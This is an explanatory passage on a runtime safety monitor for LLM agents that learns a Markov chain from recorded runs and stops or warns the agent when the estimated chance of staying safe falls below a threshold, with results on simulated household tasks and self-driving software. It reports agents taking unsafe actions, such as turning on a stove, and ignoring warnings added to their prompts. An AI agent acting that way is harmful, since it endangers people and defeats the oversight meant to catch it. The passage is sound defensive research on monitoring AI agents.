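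2. From recorded runs, the program counts how often each combination of answers follows each other one. In the example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 observed transitions from the starting combination, or about 17%.
3. These frequencies define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard program calculates the probability of never reaching the unsafe state from each combination.
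4. While the agent acts, the monitor looks up this probability and intervenes if it is below $h$.

By default, the monitor's look-ahead has no step limit, but it can also use a finite $N$. The calculation assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs. The monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, which the agent may ignore, whereas a shield can replace the agent's action.

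Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task.

| Intervention | Threshold $h$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

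Without a monitor, the two percentages add up to 100%, which suggests that every run either completed the task safely or was unsafe. If so, stopping the agent at $h = 0.9$ prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the successful ones, so the monitor did not distinguish them very well. Warnings worked much better, with nearly as many completed tasks as stopping at $h = 0.3$ and about half as many unsafe runs.

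Wang, Wei and colleagues also applied the monitor to self-driving software that does not use a language model. At $h = 0.3$, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance. The false-alarm rate was 75% at $h = 0.5$ and 100% at $h = 0.7$. The only setting without false alarms therefore lets the car continue when the predicted risk of a violation is as high as 70%, which is too high for a safety requirement. The researchers attribute the false alarms mainly to high thresholds being strict and partly to errors in the learned chain.

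Thirty runs are too few to build an accurate chain. For the household tasks, it would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of staying safe with a margin of error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. Even then, the monitor could not reliably distinguish a 90% chance of staying safe from an 80% chance.
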